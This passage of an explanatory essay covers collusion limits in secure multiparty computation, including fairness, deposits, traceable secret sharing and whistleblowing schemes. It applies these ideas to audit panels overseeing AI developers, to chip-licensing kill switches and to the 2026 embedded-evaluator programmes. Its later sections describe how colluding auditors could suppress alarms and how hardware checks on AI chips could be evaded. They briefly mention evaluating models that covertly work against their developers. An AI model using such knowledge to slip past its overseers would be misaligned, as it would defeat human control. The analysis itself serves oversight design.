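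Suppose a protocol for this game had full security against any one malicious party and kept the inputs private from any two. It would fail in the following way:

1. Let everyone play honestly, with a random guess and a random digit. At the start, A and B can't tell what the digit is. By the end, they know it whenever the guess is right, which is a third of the time. Let q be the first round after which they can do this.
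2. In the same way, B and C together can eventually recognise A's guess whenever it matches the digit. Assume that they can't do so before round q. If they can, the attack works with A and C swapped.
3. Now A and B collude. A sends nothing from round q onwards, but C's messages for round q still arrive. A and B therefore know whether A's guess was right.
4. C doesn't know that B is corrupted. Because the protocol has full security against A alone, B and C must be able to finish the game with some substitute for A's guess. B then gets the digit about a third of the time.
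5. If B got the digit only when A's original guess was right, B and C could have recognised that guess before round q. They would only have had to play out the rest of the game in private, as if A had gone silent. Step 2 assumes that they can't do this, so B must sometimes get the digit when A's guess was wrong.

Because B and C can finish without A, A and B get a second guess when they collude. They therefore learn the digit more than a third of the time, which would be impossible with the accountant.

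The proof extends to more parties by dividing them into three groups. With five companies, t = 2 and s = 3, companies 1 and 2 can play the role of A, company 3 that of B, and companies 4 and 5 that of C. Full security against two corrupt companies means that the protocol must still produce an output if either pair drops out. One of the pairs can then collude with company 3 to carry out the attack, which takes three corrupt companies in total.

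Cleve's theorem does not imply this result, because security with abort does not guarantee fairness. The attack also does not depend on rushing, because A can decide to stay silent in round q before seeing C's message. A network that forced simultaneous messages would therefore not prevent it.

The proof needs a round in which A and B's knowledge rises noticeably. If the number of rounds grows with the key length, a protocol could release information so gradually that no such round exists. The 2006 paper left this case open, and the combined paper by Ishai and colleagues showed that even in this case no general protocol achieves both guarantees.

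### When a second answer does no harm

The theorem only partly applies to some functions, because the colluders learn nothing new from a second answer. Ishai and colleagues describe a variant of their two-phase protocol that never switches to the honest-majority protocol. When someone breaks off the first phase, the others expel the culprit and rerun the phase with a default input, as in Cohen and Lindell's loop, so s colluders can force at most s + 1 runs. The variant still has full security against a malicious minority.

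A malicious majority may see a new result in every run. In a yes-or-no vote, the colluders learn nothing extra by changing their votes and counting again, because they can already subtract their own votes from the first tally to find how many honest voters chose each side. The same is true of the five companies' total.

For other functions, the extra runs can reveal much more than a single run should. Suppose the result shows only whether company 5 lost more than a figure that company 1 enters, and companies 1 to 4 collude. In the first run, company 1 enters a figure in the middle of the possible range. The colluders read the answer, company 2 breaks off, and company 1 enters a better-chosen figure in the next run. Companies 3 and 4 can each force one more run in the same way. If the loss is a whole number of millions from 0 to 15 million dollars, four answers are enough to find it, whereas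 one run should only have halved that range.

Even in a vote, the variant does not achieve security with abort against a malicious majority. Colluders who have seen one tally can change their votes in the next run to produce a tie or to make the number of yes votes even. Ishai and colleagues accept this because the attack requires a malicious majority, and they consider the honest minority's privacy more important in that case.

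### Other ways to divide the guarantees

The designer can also set separate thresholds for privacy and for a correct result. A protocol by Jutla, Manohar and Roy (2025) keeps the inputs private if fewer than a third of the parties are malicious, and delivers the correct result if fewer than half are. With nine parties, privacy holds against up to two malicious parties and the result is correct against up to four. After a preparatory phase, the protocol needs about as much communication as the best protocols that withstand fewer than a third. Jutla and colleagues suggest using it for auctions and national elections, where a certified outcome matters most.

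Other combinations of guarantees depend on the adversary's computing power. *Best of Both Worlds*, by Acharya, Hazay and colleagues, considers protocols that must be secure both against an adversary with unlimited computing power who can corrupt only certain groups and against one with limited power who can corrupt any number of parties. One protocol can provide both guarantees if neither includes guaranteed delivery of the output. Adding full security against even one malicious party would violate the limit on t + s.

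Counting colluders is too crude when some parties are more likely to collude than others. In *On Achieving "Best-in-the-Multiverse" MPC*, Acharya, Hazay and Venkitasubramaniam (2025) therefore let the designer list the groups that might collude. They work out exactly when one protocol can combine guaranteed output delivery, fairness and security with abort against adversaries with limited or unlimited computing power, each with its own list of groups. For a secret that has to last, the limit on t + s becomes the rule that a group that may disappear and a group that must not read the secret can't together include everyone. If companies 1 and 2 have the same owner and may leave together, companies 3, 4 and 5 must be able to open the secret without them, so nothing can stop those three from opening it early.

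## What restores fairness or deters cheating

Cleve's theorem applies to parties that can only compute and exchange messages. Companies also have reputations, money and access to courts. A protocol that uses these can remove the benefit of quitting early or penalize it, but each one it uses is something else the parties must trust.

### Naming the quitter

A protocol has identifiable abort if, whenever a run fails, all the honest parties learn the identity of at least one corrupted party. Cohen and Lindell point out that an attacker then cannot keep stopping runs undetected. They also show that this guarantee is impossible in general without a broadcast channel if a third or more of the parties may be corrupted.

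*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) explains that with an honest majority, identifying a party that quits is enough for full security. The five companies first compute secret shares of the total, from which two colluders learn nothing. After each failed run, they expel the company that quit and start again.

With a dishonest majority, the same loop makes a coin toss less fair. Suppose that three of the five companies collude to get a 1, and that they see each result before the others do. Whenever it is a 0, one of them quits, and the remaining companies expel it and toss again. Identifying the company that quit does not undo the advantage of having seen the result first. The colluders can force three new tosses, so the final result is 0 only if four tosses in a row come up 0. It is 1 with probability 15/16, a bias of 7/16.

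The loop is also slow for large groups, because each colluder can force another run. Cohen and colleagues hand the work to a small committee while everyone else checks it. To choose the committee, each party publicly picks one of several bins at random, and the members of the emptiest bin serve. Colluders who crowd into one bin make it fuller and so less likely to be chosen. By their formula, if 3,000 of 10,000 parties are corrupted, the chance that a committee of 500 has more than 250 corrupted members is at most about one in 80,000. If it has 250 or fewer, the colluders can force about 250 extra runs instead of 3,000.

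### Deposits

Bitcoin lets people attach conditions to a payment, and its public ledger enforces those conditions. *Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) uses them to build a timed commitment, in which a person who commits to a secret also locks up a deposit and loses it if they don't reveal the secret in time. In Blum's coin toss, Alice would lose her deposit if she hung up instead of revealing her secret.

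Bentov and Kumaresan extended the idea to general computations in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (2014). A party that quits after receiving the result pays a penalty everyone agreed on beforehand. Their building block is a payment called claim-or-refund. The payee can take the money before a deadline by publishing a specified secret, and otherwise it goes back to the payer.

Suppose companies 1 and 2 set the penalty at $1,000. A protocol that is secure with abort gives each of them one piece of the result. Both pieces are necessary to read it, and anyone can check whether a published piece is genuine. The exchange then runs as follows:

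1. Company 1 locks $1,000, which company 2 can claim until Friday by publishing both pieces.
2. Company 2 locks $1,000, which company 1 can claim until Wednesday by publishing its own piece.
3. Company 1 publishes its piece and takes company 2's $1,000. Company 2 now has both pieces and can read the result.
4. Company 2 publishes both pieces and takes company 1's $1,000. Company 1 can now read the result too.

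| What happens | Company 1 | Company 2 | Who has the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish | $0 | $0 | Both |
| Company 1 never publishes | $0 | $0 | Neither |
| Company 1 publishes, company 2 does not | +$1,000 | −$1,000 | Company 2 |

The order of the deposits matters. If company 2 locked its money first, company 1 could claim it at once and never lock its own.

The outcome in the last row of the table is still unfair, and the deposit only determines how much the cheater pays for it. Suppose the result is a coin toss for a car worth $5,000. If company 2 sees that it has lost and goes silent, company 1 tosses a coin alone, and company 2 still wins the car half the time. Quitting is therefore worth $2,500 on average, so a penalty of $3,000 deters it but one of $1,000 does not. The companies have to know roughly what cheating is worth before they can set the penalty, and they have to be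 able to lock up that much money.

With more than two parties, a party that quits pays the penalty to every party left without the result. Kumaresan, Vaikuntanathan and Vasudevan describe such protocols as secure against any number of corrupted parties. But a coalition loses nothing by paying its own members, so only payments to honest parties deter it.

Deposits can also burden honest parties unequally, because some have to lock up more money or do so for longer. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* calls a protocol financially fair if all honest participants end up equally well off after counting the cost of waiting for their money. Bentov and Kumaresan's protocol for several parties fails this test, although some later penalty protocols pass it. Deposits can be large, too. In earlier Bitcoin lotteries, each player's deposit grew with the square of the number of players, according to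 *Constant-deposit multiparty lotteries on Bitcoin* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2017), which presents a lottery that keeps the deposit constant. Honest parties can lose money by accident, because cheating and a failed internet connection look the same on a ledger.

### A public bulletin board

Cleve's attacker reads its own output in private and then stops sending messages. In 2017, Choudhuri and colleagues removed this privacy by using a public bulletin board. Anyone can post on the board, nobody can erase a post, and the board issues an unforgeable proof of each post. Blockchains approximate such a board.

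The five companies first run a protocol that is secure with abort. The protocol gives each company a locked copy of the total and one share of a release code. The lock opens only with the board's proof that someone has posted the code. The companies then send one another their shares of the code.

A colluder can still collect everyone else's shares and withhold its own. Only it then knows the code, but to read the total it has to post the code on the board, where the other companies can use it to open their copies. Either everyone can read the total or nobody can, even if four of the five companies collude. The lock also needs a deadline, because otherwise the colluder could wait until the others had given up and then post the code.

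Choudhuri and colleagues gave two ways to build the lock. The first is trusted hardware, a sealed chip at each company that holds the total and checks the proof of posting before releasing it. This fails if a company can break into its own chip. The second is witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that anyone who has a solution to a stated problem, in this case a valid proof of posting, can read it. Witness encryption needs no special chips, but the known constructions are far too slow for practical use.

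The result does not contradict Cleve's theorem, because the adversary cannot corrupt the board. If the board's operators joined the colluders, they could issue a proof for a posting that they hid from everyone else. The companies therefore have to trust the operators, rather than one another, for fairness.

### A referee for disputes

Blum's judge could force the parties to finish a coin toss. Optimistic fair exchange, which Asokan, Schunter and Waidner developed in the 1990s, likewise brings in an outsider only when something goes wrong. Suppose two companies want to exchange signatures on a contract, and neither wants to sign first.

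1. Company 1 encrypts its signature with the referee's public key and sends it to company 2, with a proof that the encrypted message really contains the signature.
2. Company 2 checks the proof and sends its own signature.
3. Company 1 sends its signature unencrypted.

If company 1 skips the last step, company 2 sends company 1's encrypted signature and its own signature to the referee. The referee decrypts company 1's signature for company 2 and passes company 2's signature to company 1. If company 2 never replies after step 1, company 1 can ask the referee to cancel the exchange. When both companies are honest, the referee does nothing and does not learn that there was a contract.

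The method is efficient, but a corrupt referee could decrypt company 1's signature for company 2 and give company 1 nothing in return. Companies can reduce this risk by splitting the referee's key among several referees so that no minority of them can use it. The companies then need an honest majority among the referees instead of among themselves.

### Parties who cheat only for gain

A protocol for parties who cheat only when they benefit from it can be less strict than one that must withstand any behaviour. In 2004, Halpern and Teague studied secret sharing under this assumption. Suppose three companies each hold a share of a secret, all three shares are needed to recover it, and each company would most like to be the only one to learn it. Sending its share does not help a company learn the secret, but it may help the others, so no company sends anything.

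Setting a fixed number of rounds doesn't help. In the last round, a company has nothing to lose by withholding its share. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Halpern and Teague deter cheating by keeping the companies from knowing which round will be the last. In a simplified version, most rounds are dummies that reveal nothing, and everyone stops permanently as soon as one company withholds its share. Suppose the secret is worth 6 to a company if all three learn it and 10 if it alone does, and each round has a 1/5 chance of being real. Withholding a share in any round is then worth 1/5 × 10 = 2 on average, while cooperating to the end is worth 6.

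This works only if nobody can recognise the real round before sending a share. It also depends on what the companies want. If being the only one to know the secret were worth more than 30, a company would gain by cheating. A company that would be happy for nobody to learn the secret has no reason to cooperate.

Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Breaking Omertà* that most research on rational parties treats each party as acting alone. In 2018, Chung, Shi and colleagues introduced coalitions into the study of coin tossing. One of their requirements is that no coalition can gain by cheating.

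This is enough for some lotteries. Four companies can draw lots for a prize by holding a knockout tournament of Blum's coin tosses, in which any company that quits a match loses it. Even if the other three collude, an honest company wins each of its two matches with probability at least 1/2, so it wins the prize with probability at least 1/4. As in the divorce, the rule works only if the organisers know what the companies want.

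### Collusion that leaves no trace

A penalty can be applied only if others can detect the cheating. Everyone can see when a party quits, but if three companies pool their shares in private, neither a bulletin board nor a referee will reveal it. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this weakness in services that keep a message locked until some condition is met, such as those that store allegations of misconduct. If enough of the agents running the service collude, they can open the message early without being detected.

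Covert security, which Aumann and Lindell introduced in 2007, makes some hidden cheating risky. Suppose company 1 has to prepare random data for the others to compute with. It prepares ten sets and signs them all. The others inspect nine at random and use the tenth. If company 1 has falsified one set, they catch it nine times out of ten. A fine then deters it if

9/10 × fine > 1/10 × gain,

so the fine has to be more than a ninth of the gain.

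In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi showed how signatures can let anyone, including a court, verify that the false data came from company 1. The protocol has to keep company 1 from learning which sets the others are inspecting until they hold the signed evidence. Otherwise, company 1 could quit whenever they picked the false set and blame a technical fault.

These inspections reveal false messages, but colluders who only want to read a secret don't need to send any, so all ten of their sets would be correct.

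### Tracing a share to its seller

Traceable secret sharing addresses the problem of parties selling their shares of a secret. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a buyer who advertises for shares of someone's data, pays well, and promises the sellers that they can't be caught.

In Boneh, Partap and Rotem's version (*Traceable Secret Sharing*, 2024), the sellers are too few to recover the secret themselves. They build a "reconstruction box", a program that contains their shares and outputs the secret when the buyer enters enough other shares. The investigator can only give the box inputs and observe its outputs.

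The shares of the number 7 from earlier show how a box can give its makers away. The five companies held 2, 7, 9, 8 and 4, and any three shares recovered the secret. Suppose two companies have put their shares into a box that accepts one more. Company 3 helps the investigator and enters its true share, 9, and the box outputs 7. It then enters 10 instead. The output changes by company 3's multiplier in the recovery formula, which depends on whose shares are already in the box:

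| Sellers | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a share of 10 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 4 |

Every pair gives a different answer, so a single false share exposes both sellers.

Real boxes may answer only some of the time or reject inputs that look like a test. The investigator must also convince a court, even though a dealer who knows all five shares could have built the box to frame someone. Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, found that sellers could easily build boxes that defeat tracing in all previous schemes. They propose stricter definitions and new schemes that meet them, one of which needs only one-way functions. Their schemes, like one by Farràs and Guiot (2025), also cover rules other than a simple threshold.

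Tracing requires a box that depends on the sellers' shares. If companies 1, 2 and 3 collude, they can recover the number 7 and sell that instead, and nobody can tell from the number who sold it. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which extends tracing to secrets stored in quantum states, excludes such coalitions for this reason.

An investigator has more evidence when a group uses one key to decrypt many messages, because a buyer wants a decoder that keeps working, and the investigator can test that decoder. Boneh, Partap and Rotem write in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that in existing systems, a large enough group can sell a decryption key that reveals nothing about the sellers. Their remedy lets an investigator trace a decoder to at least one of the parties who made it, even if there were enough of them to decrypt on their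 own. But the investigator first has to find the decoder, and a careful buyer will keep it hidden.

### Turning colluders against one another

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to deter shareholders from colluding to open a secret before a set date. Each shareholder puts down a deposit before receiving a share. If a group opens the secret early, at least one member can prove this to a "judge", a public program that confiscates deposits.

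Having the dealer sign every share does not produce reliable evidence of collusion, even though a shareholder who received another's signed share could show it to a judge as proof that the other had passed it on. The colluders can strip off the signatures before exchanging shares, and a dishonest dealer can team up with one shareholder to frame another. The colluders can also run a secure multiparty computation of their own, which takes their shares as inputs and outputs only the secret. None of them then sees another's share, so none has anything to show the judge.

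Dziembowski and colleagues block the third route with hash functions, which turn any input into a short scrambled string. A single computer can calculate hashes orders of magnitude faster than a group that computes on shares. Recovering the secret requires so many hashes that the colluders cannot calculate them jointly in time. One of them therefore has to calculate them on its own machine, and the list of inputs it hashed becomes the proof.

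If the colluders open the secret only some of the time, they produce a proof about as often. An honest shareholder is safe from false accusations even if the dealer and all the other shareholders conspire. However, the honest parties must also jointly compute n²κ hashes when they share the secret, where κ is the security parameter. For five companies with κ = 128, that is 3,200 hashes.

The scheme has clear limits:

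- It offers no protection if a single adversary controls enough shareholders to recover the secret, because that adversary has nobody to betray it. Three companies with the same owner would be such a case.
- Honest shareholders cannot expose anyone. Only a colluder ever holds a proof.
- The colluders can send all their data to one trusted member, who is then the only possible witness.
- A proof is worthless after the official opening date, when everyone may know the secret.

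The original scheme also assumes that the colluders have no trusted helper, such as a program on a blockchain. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) give a version that stays secure even if the colluders use one, and that doesn't require the honest parties to do the joint hashing.

A proof deters collusion only if someone has a reason to submit it. Kelkar and colleagues studied colluders who guard against informers with a contract of their own. Each colluder puts money into a fund, which destroys all of it if anyone informs on the group. Anonymity does not spare the informer this loss, because the fund can destroy the money without identifying who informed. *Breaking the Secret* (2026), which proposes rewarding AI-controlled robots for reporting colluding robots, relies on this kind of anonymity to protect informers from retaliation.

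Suppose it takes k colluders to open the secret, each has left a deposit D with the judge, and an informer receives all the others' deposits. Informing is then worth (k − 1)D. If each colluder has more than this at stake in the private fund, none of them will inform. With k = 3 and deposits of $1 million, a private fund of a little over $2 million per colluder is enough to keep them quiet.

Kelkar and colleagues prove that no whistleblowing scheme can do much better than this, and that none works against colluders who can lock up unlimited sums. They also give a scheme that comes close to the limit and becomes more effective as k grows, because each colluder then has to put up many times its official deposit. Collusion is also harder for parties who provide a continuing service. If they secretly sell a client something they should have recorded publicly, their official deposits remain at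 risk for as long as they stay in business. The client's money would therefore have to stay in the private fund indefinitely, which would make the purchase hardly worthwhile.

### How large the penalty has to be

The gain from a single leak can continue for years. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study committees that hold the key to pending blockchain transactions. Early access to these transactions lets a trader place orders ahead of them. The paper shows that a penalty deters a group from leaking exactly when it is at least as large as the value of everything that one leak would open, with later gains discounted.

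Suppose the five companies use the same key for five years to protect a confidential figure every month, and early access to each figure is worth $100,000. Three colluders who sell the key in the first month expose 60 figures, worth $6 million without discounting. Deterring them takes a deposit of $2 million from each company. With a new, unrelated key every month, a leak exposes only one figure, and a deposit of about $33,000 from each company is enough. Refreshing the shares of the old key would not lower the required deposit, because the buyer already has the key.

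These sums assume that the leak becomes public and that the colluders always pay. Lin and colleagues allow for uncertainty by multiplying the fine by the probability of tracing a culprit. If investigators succeed only one time in ten, the fine for selling the five-year key must be $60 million. For shares pooled in private and never sold, the probability may be close to zero, in which case no fine a company could pay would be large enough.

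## What each task of an audit panel requires of its members

The five companies wanted only a total, but five auditors who oversee an AI developer may have several jobs: warning the public of a danger, guarding confidential documents, licensing training runs, or voting on whether a model is safe to release. The number of auditors who must be honest depends on the job.

### What the proposals assume

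*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI developers. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and take less on trust.

| Level | Who audits | What the auditors take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One organisation or a small team | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
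| 2 | One or more accredited organisations | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several accredited auditors, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Several independently selected teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

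Brundage and colleagues consider the first level achievable now, the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible today. They also state that a third-level audit cannot detect extremely sophisticated deception involving "multiparty collusion".

The third level assumes one honest auditor, which is enough for only some tasks. If four of five auditors are corrupt, the fifth can still publish a warning, but can't win a vote or stop the others from opening a document that requires three keys.

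Even a warning depends on who writes the report. In the third-level design, a lead auditor can subcontract specialised teams. If a corrupt lead auditor writes the report alone, it can leave out what an honest subcontractor found, however many firms take part. An oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself, but this helps only if the subcontractor's finding reaches that body.

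At the fourth level, Brundage and colleagues ask for verification by several teams with "no shared dependencies". But they also allow a single lead auditor to work with subcontractors, which would bring back the same weakness.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another's use of thousands of AI chips: security features in the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Any of the six could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, so a cheating state would have to defeat them all.

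If each of the six checks misses a given violation half the time, independently of the others, all six miss it only once in 64 times. But each check can also wrongly flag an innocent state. If each does so in one inspection out of 20, at least one of the six raises a false alarm in more than a quarter of inspections. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical checks until research has made a lot of progress, and they note that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal they are.

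### Raising an alarm

Suppose each of the five auditors may publish a warning without anyone's permission. A developer who wants to hide a danger has to corrupt all five, so the threshold for suppression is 4 of 5. But a single corrupted auditor, perhaps one paid by a rival, can raise a false alarm, so the threshold for false alarms is 0 of 5. If the public ignored any warning that fewer than three auditors support, a false alarm would take three corrupted auditors, but three could also suppress a true warning.

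The panel can avoid this trade-off if others can check its alarms. If auditors must attach evidence to an alarm, such as a log signed by the developer's own machines, a false alarm will fail the check no matter how many auditors support it, and one honest auditor is still enough for a true alarm to pass. However, people will waste time checking false alarms.

Much of the evidence about AI developers is confidential, so someone with access has to check whether an alarm is true. If the other auditors do this by majority vote, three corrupted members can dismiss a true alarm. An outside inspector could do it instead, but the panel would then depend on the inspector's honesty.

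METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws partly on such confidential evidence. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in February 2026. METR had seen a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. In its review, METR tried to mark where this nonpublic evidence affected its conclusions. Readers can check the rest against the published report, but they have to trust METR on the marked parts.

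An honest auditor can only warn of a danger it has seen. If five auditors divide a company into five areas and each inspects one, a single corrupted auditor can hide any problem in its area. The threshold for suppression, meaning the number of corrupted auditors the panel can tolerate before a problem can be hidden, then drops from 4 of 5 to 0 of 5. If each area is inspected by two auditors, both must be corrupted to hide a problem there, so the threshold is 1 of 5. It returns to 4 of 5 only if all five auditors inspect every area. At about $1 million for a second-level audit, five complete audits would cost about $5 million.

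Dividing the work has another drawback even if all five auditors are honest, because each may find no problems in its own area while nobody checks how the parts interact. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a larger system that chains many steps together.

The third level also assumes that the honest auditor is competent. Suppose an auditor who inspects the right area notices a certain flaw 60% of the time, independently of the others. At least one of two honest auditors then notices it 84% of the time, and at least one of five notices it 99% of the time. So even for alarms, each corrupted auditor lowers the chance of detection, including when corruption is still below the threshold.

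### Opening documents and the n + 1 rule

Suppose a developer deposits confidential documents, such as the details of a dangerous capability, for use in an emergency. It encrypts them and gives each of the five auditors a share of the key, so that any k shares can decrypt them. As with the secret number earlier, any k auditors can open the documents when they should stay shut, and any n − k + 1 can keep them shut when they should be opened. The same two numbers apply to a licence that needs k signatures or a motion that needs k votes.

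| Auditors required (k of 5) | Can misuse the power | Can block its proper use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 6, or n + 1, so the earlier trade-off applies here too. The first row covers unchecked alarms, where it takes one auditor to raise a false alarm and all five to suppress a true one.

A cleverer voting rule would not help. Take any rule in which an extra yes never turns a yes into a no, and let a be the size of the smallest group that can force a yes. No group of a − 1 members can force one. If the other n − a + 1 members all vote no, the answer must therefore be no, so they can block. The smallest blocking group, of size b, can't be larger than that, which gives

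a + b ≤ n + 1.

Giving members unequal powers can reduce the sum of the fewest members who can force a yes and the fewest who can block it. If any three of five auditors can approve, it takes three to force a yes and three to block it, so the sum is 6. If the chair must be one of the three, it still takes three to force a yes, but the chair alone can block it, so the sum falls to 4.

A panel that must withstand colluders in both directions therefore needs an honest majority whatever its voting rule, just as secret sharing does. (For a secret that has to last, the same counting gives the earlier limit t + s < n.)

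The best k depends on which failure does more harm and which is easier to notice. Auditors who pool their shares to read the documents early leave no trace, and nobody can make the documents secret again. If auditors refuse to open the documents, everyone can see who refused, and a court may be able to order them to cooperate. This favours a high k for documents, perhaps four of five. Five of five would be risky because one lost key would lock the documents permanently, as happened with the votes in the cryptographers' election.

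### Licensing chips

Signatures on a licence are easier to monitor than shares of a key. If each auditor signs separately, the licence shows who approved it. A licence can also expire, so colluders have to keep signing new ones to continue a forbidden training run.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has proposed such a scheme for AI chips. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests fitting industrial AI hardware with a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all sign a renewal every week. The bodies could use this for a "soft pause", which would reduce the world's computing power by 90 to 99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025).

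Here n and k are both 3. All three bodies must sign to keep the hardware running, so any one of them can stop it by not signing. That suits a system designed for pausing AI, but one hacked, bribed or paralysed body could halt most of the world's AI computing. Suppose each body accidentally fails to sign in one week out of a hundred, independently of the others. The hardware would then stop in about 3% of weeks, or one and a half weeks a year. If two signatures were enough, an accidental stop would happen about once in 65 years, but two corrupted bodies could keep the hardware running against the will of the third.

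Baker and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that somebody will abuse the power to switch chips off. They recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Under such a rule, the chips run until enough parties agree to stop them. If all three parties must agree, any one of them can protect a violator by refusing, and an inspected state with a vote could protect itself.

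Therefore, when the parties don't respond, Buterin's scheme stops the chips, while a rule that requires approval for enforcement leaves them running. A designer who fears an unstoppable training run more than an unnecessary pause should prefer Buterin's scheme, and one who fears a takeover of the off switch should prefer the approval rule. With three parties and a majority rule, causing either harm on purpose takes two corrupted parties under both designs. The default then matters mainly for accidents, such as lost keys and broken connections, that stop parties from responding.

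Buterin adds that the weekly signatures should not name a device. A signature that renews one machine would then renew them all, so the three bodies could not use the signatures to keep a favoured company running while shutting down its rivals, or to license a single training run.

Licensing single runs requires hardware that can distinguish one run from another. Baker and colleagues consider several devices, including flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which are an example of a network tap. Both sides would vet the device, which would intercept the data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared use. A panel could in principle license a particular run this way, but that would also allow favouritism. If three of five auditors must sign each licence, three colluders could license a friend's dangerous run or refuse a rival's harmless one.

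No quorum protects against a flaw in the device. A manufacturer who has built in a back door, for example, can ignore the signatures. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips.

### Voting on a verdict

If the five auditors vote on whether a model is safe enough to release, three corrupted auditors can pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because a corrupted auditor can enter a false vote just as a company can enter a false loss.

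Three honest auditors who agree can outvote two corrupted ones, but honest auditors sometimes disagree. Suppose each honest auditor reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, independently of the others, and every corrupted one votes for the wrong verdict.

| Corrupted auditors | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 100% |

If two of the five auditors are corrupted, the verdict is right only if all three honest ones are right. The threshold of 2 of 5 therefore guarantees a correct verdict only in clear cases. In hard cases, where honest experts often disagree, one or two colluders may be enough to make the verdict wrong.

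Scores work similarly. If the panel averages five risk scores, a single extreme score can move the result. If it takes the median, two colluders can't push the result outside the range of the honest scores, but they can choose where in that range it falls. For example, if the three honest auditors give 3, 4 and 8 out of 10, the colluders can make the median 3 by both giving 0, or 8 by both giving 10.

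### The auditing arrangements of 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes an OpenAI post that describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of safety controls. Neither description includes a minimum number of auditors.

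Anthropic started with METR in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The company's risks, incidents and practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations, adversarial tests, and whether models behave as intended |
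| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training runs |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |

The evaluators assess and report, so their task is to raise alarms. They mostly divide the work among themselves, so they provide less protection than their number suggests. Several of OpenAI's evaluators look at alignment, so more than one may notice a problem there. But if Transluce overlooked or concealed a gap in the tests after training, nobody else on the list has the job of finding it, and a corruption threshold is not meaningful with only one auditor.

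Not every evaluator at Anthropic can raise an alarm alone. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, need approval to publish. Even if SecureBio were honest and found a danger, it would therefore need permission to warn the public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the current review. Evaluators in the second and third tiers can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, which these evaluators can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted content. METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

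At OpenAI, the dispute is about what evaluators can see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the employees who have something to report.

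OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn which parts of the company nobody inspected.

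Both companies choose their own evaluators, which CNA reports as a concern among experts. Who chooses the auditors matters more than how many there are. Suppose that 20 organisations are qualified to audit AI developers and that five of them would keep quiet to please a client. A dishonest developer that chooses its own panel of five can pick those five, and every task then fails. If somebody else chose the panel, or the parties drew it by lot, the developer could not ensure that those five were picked.

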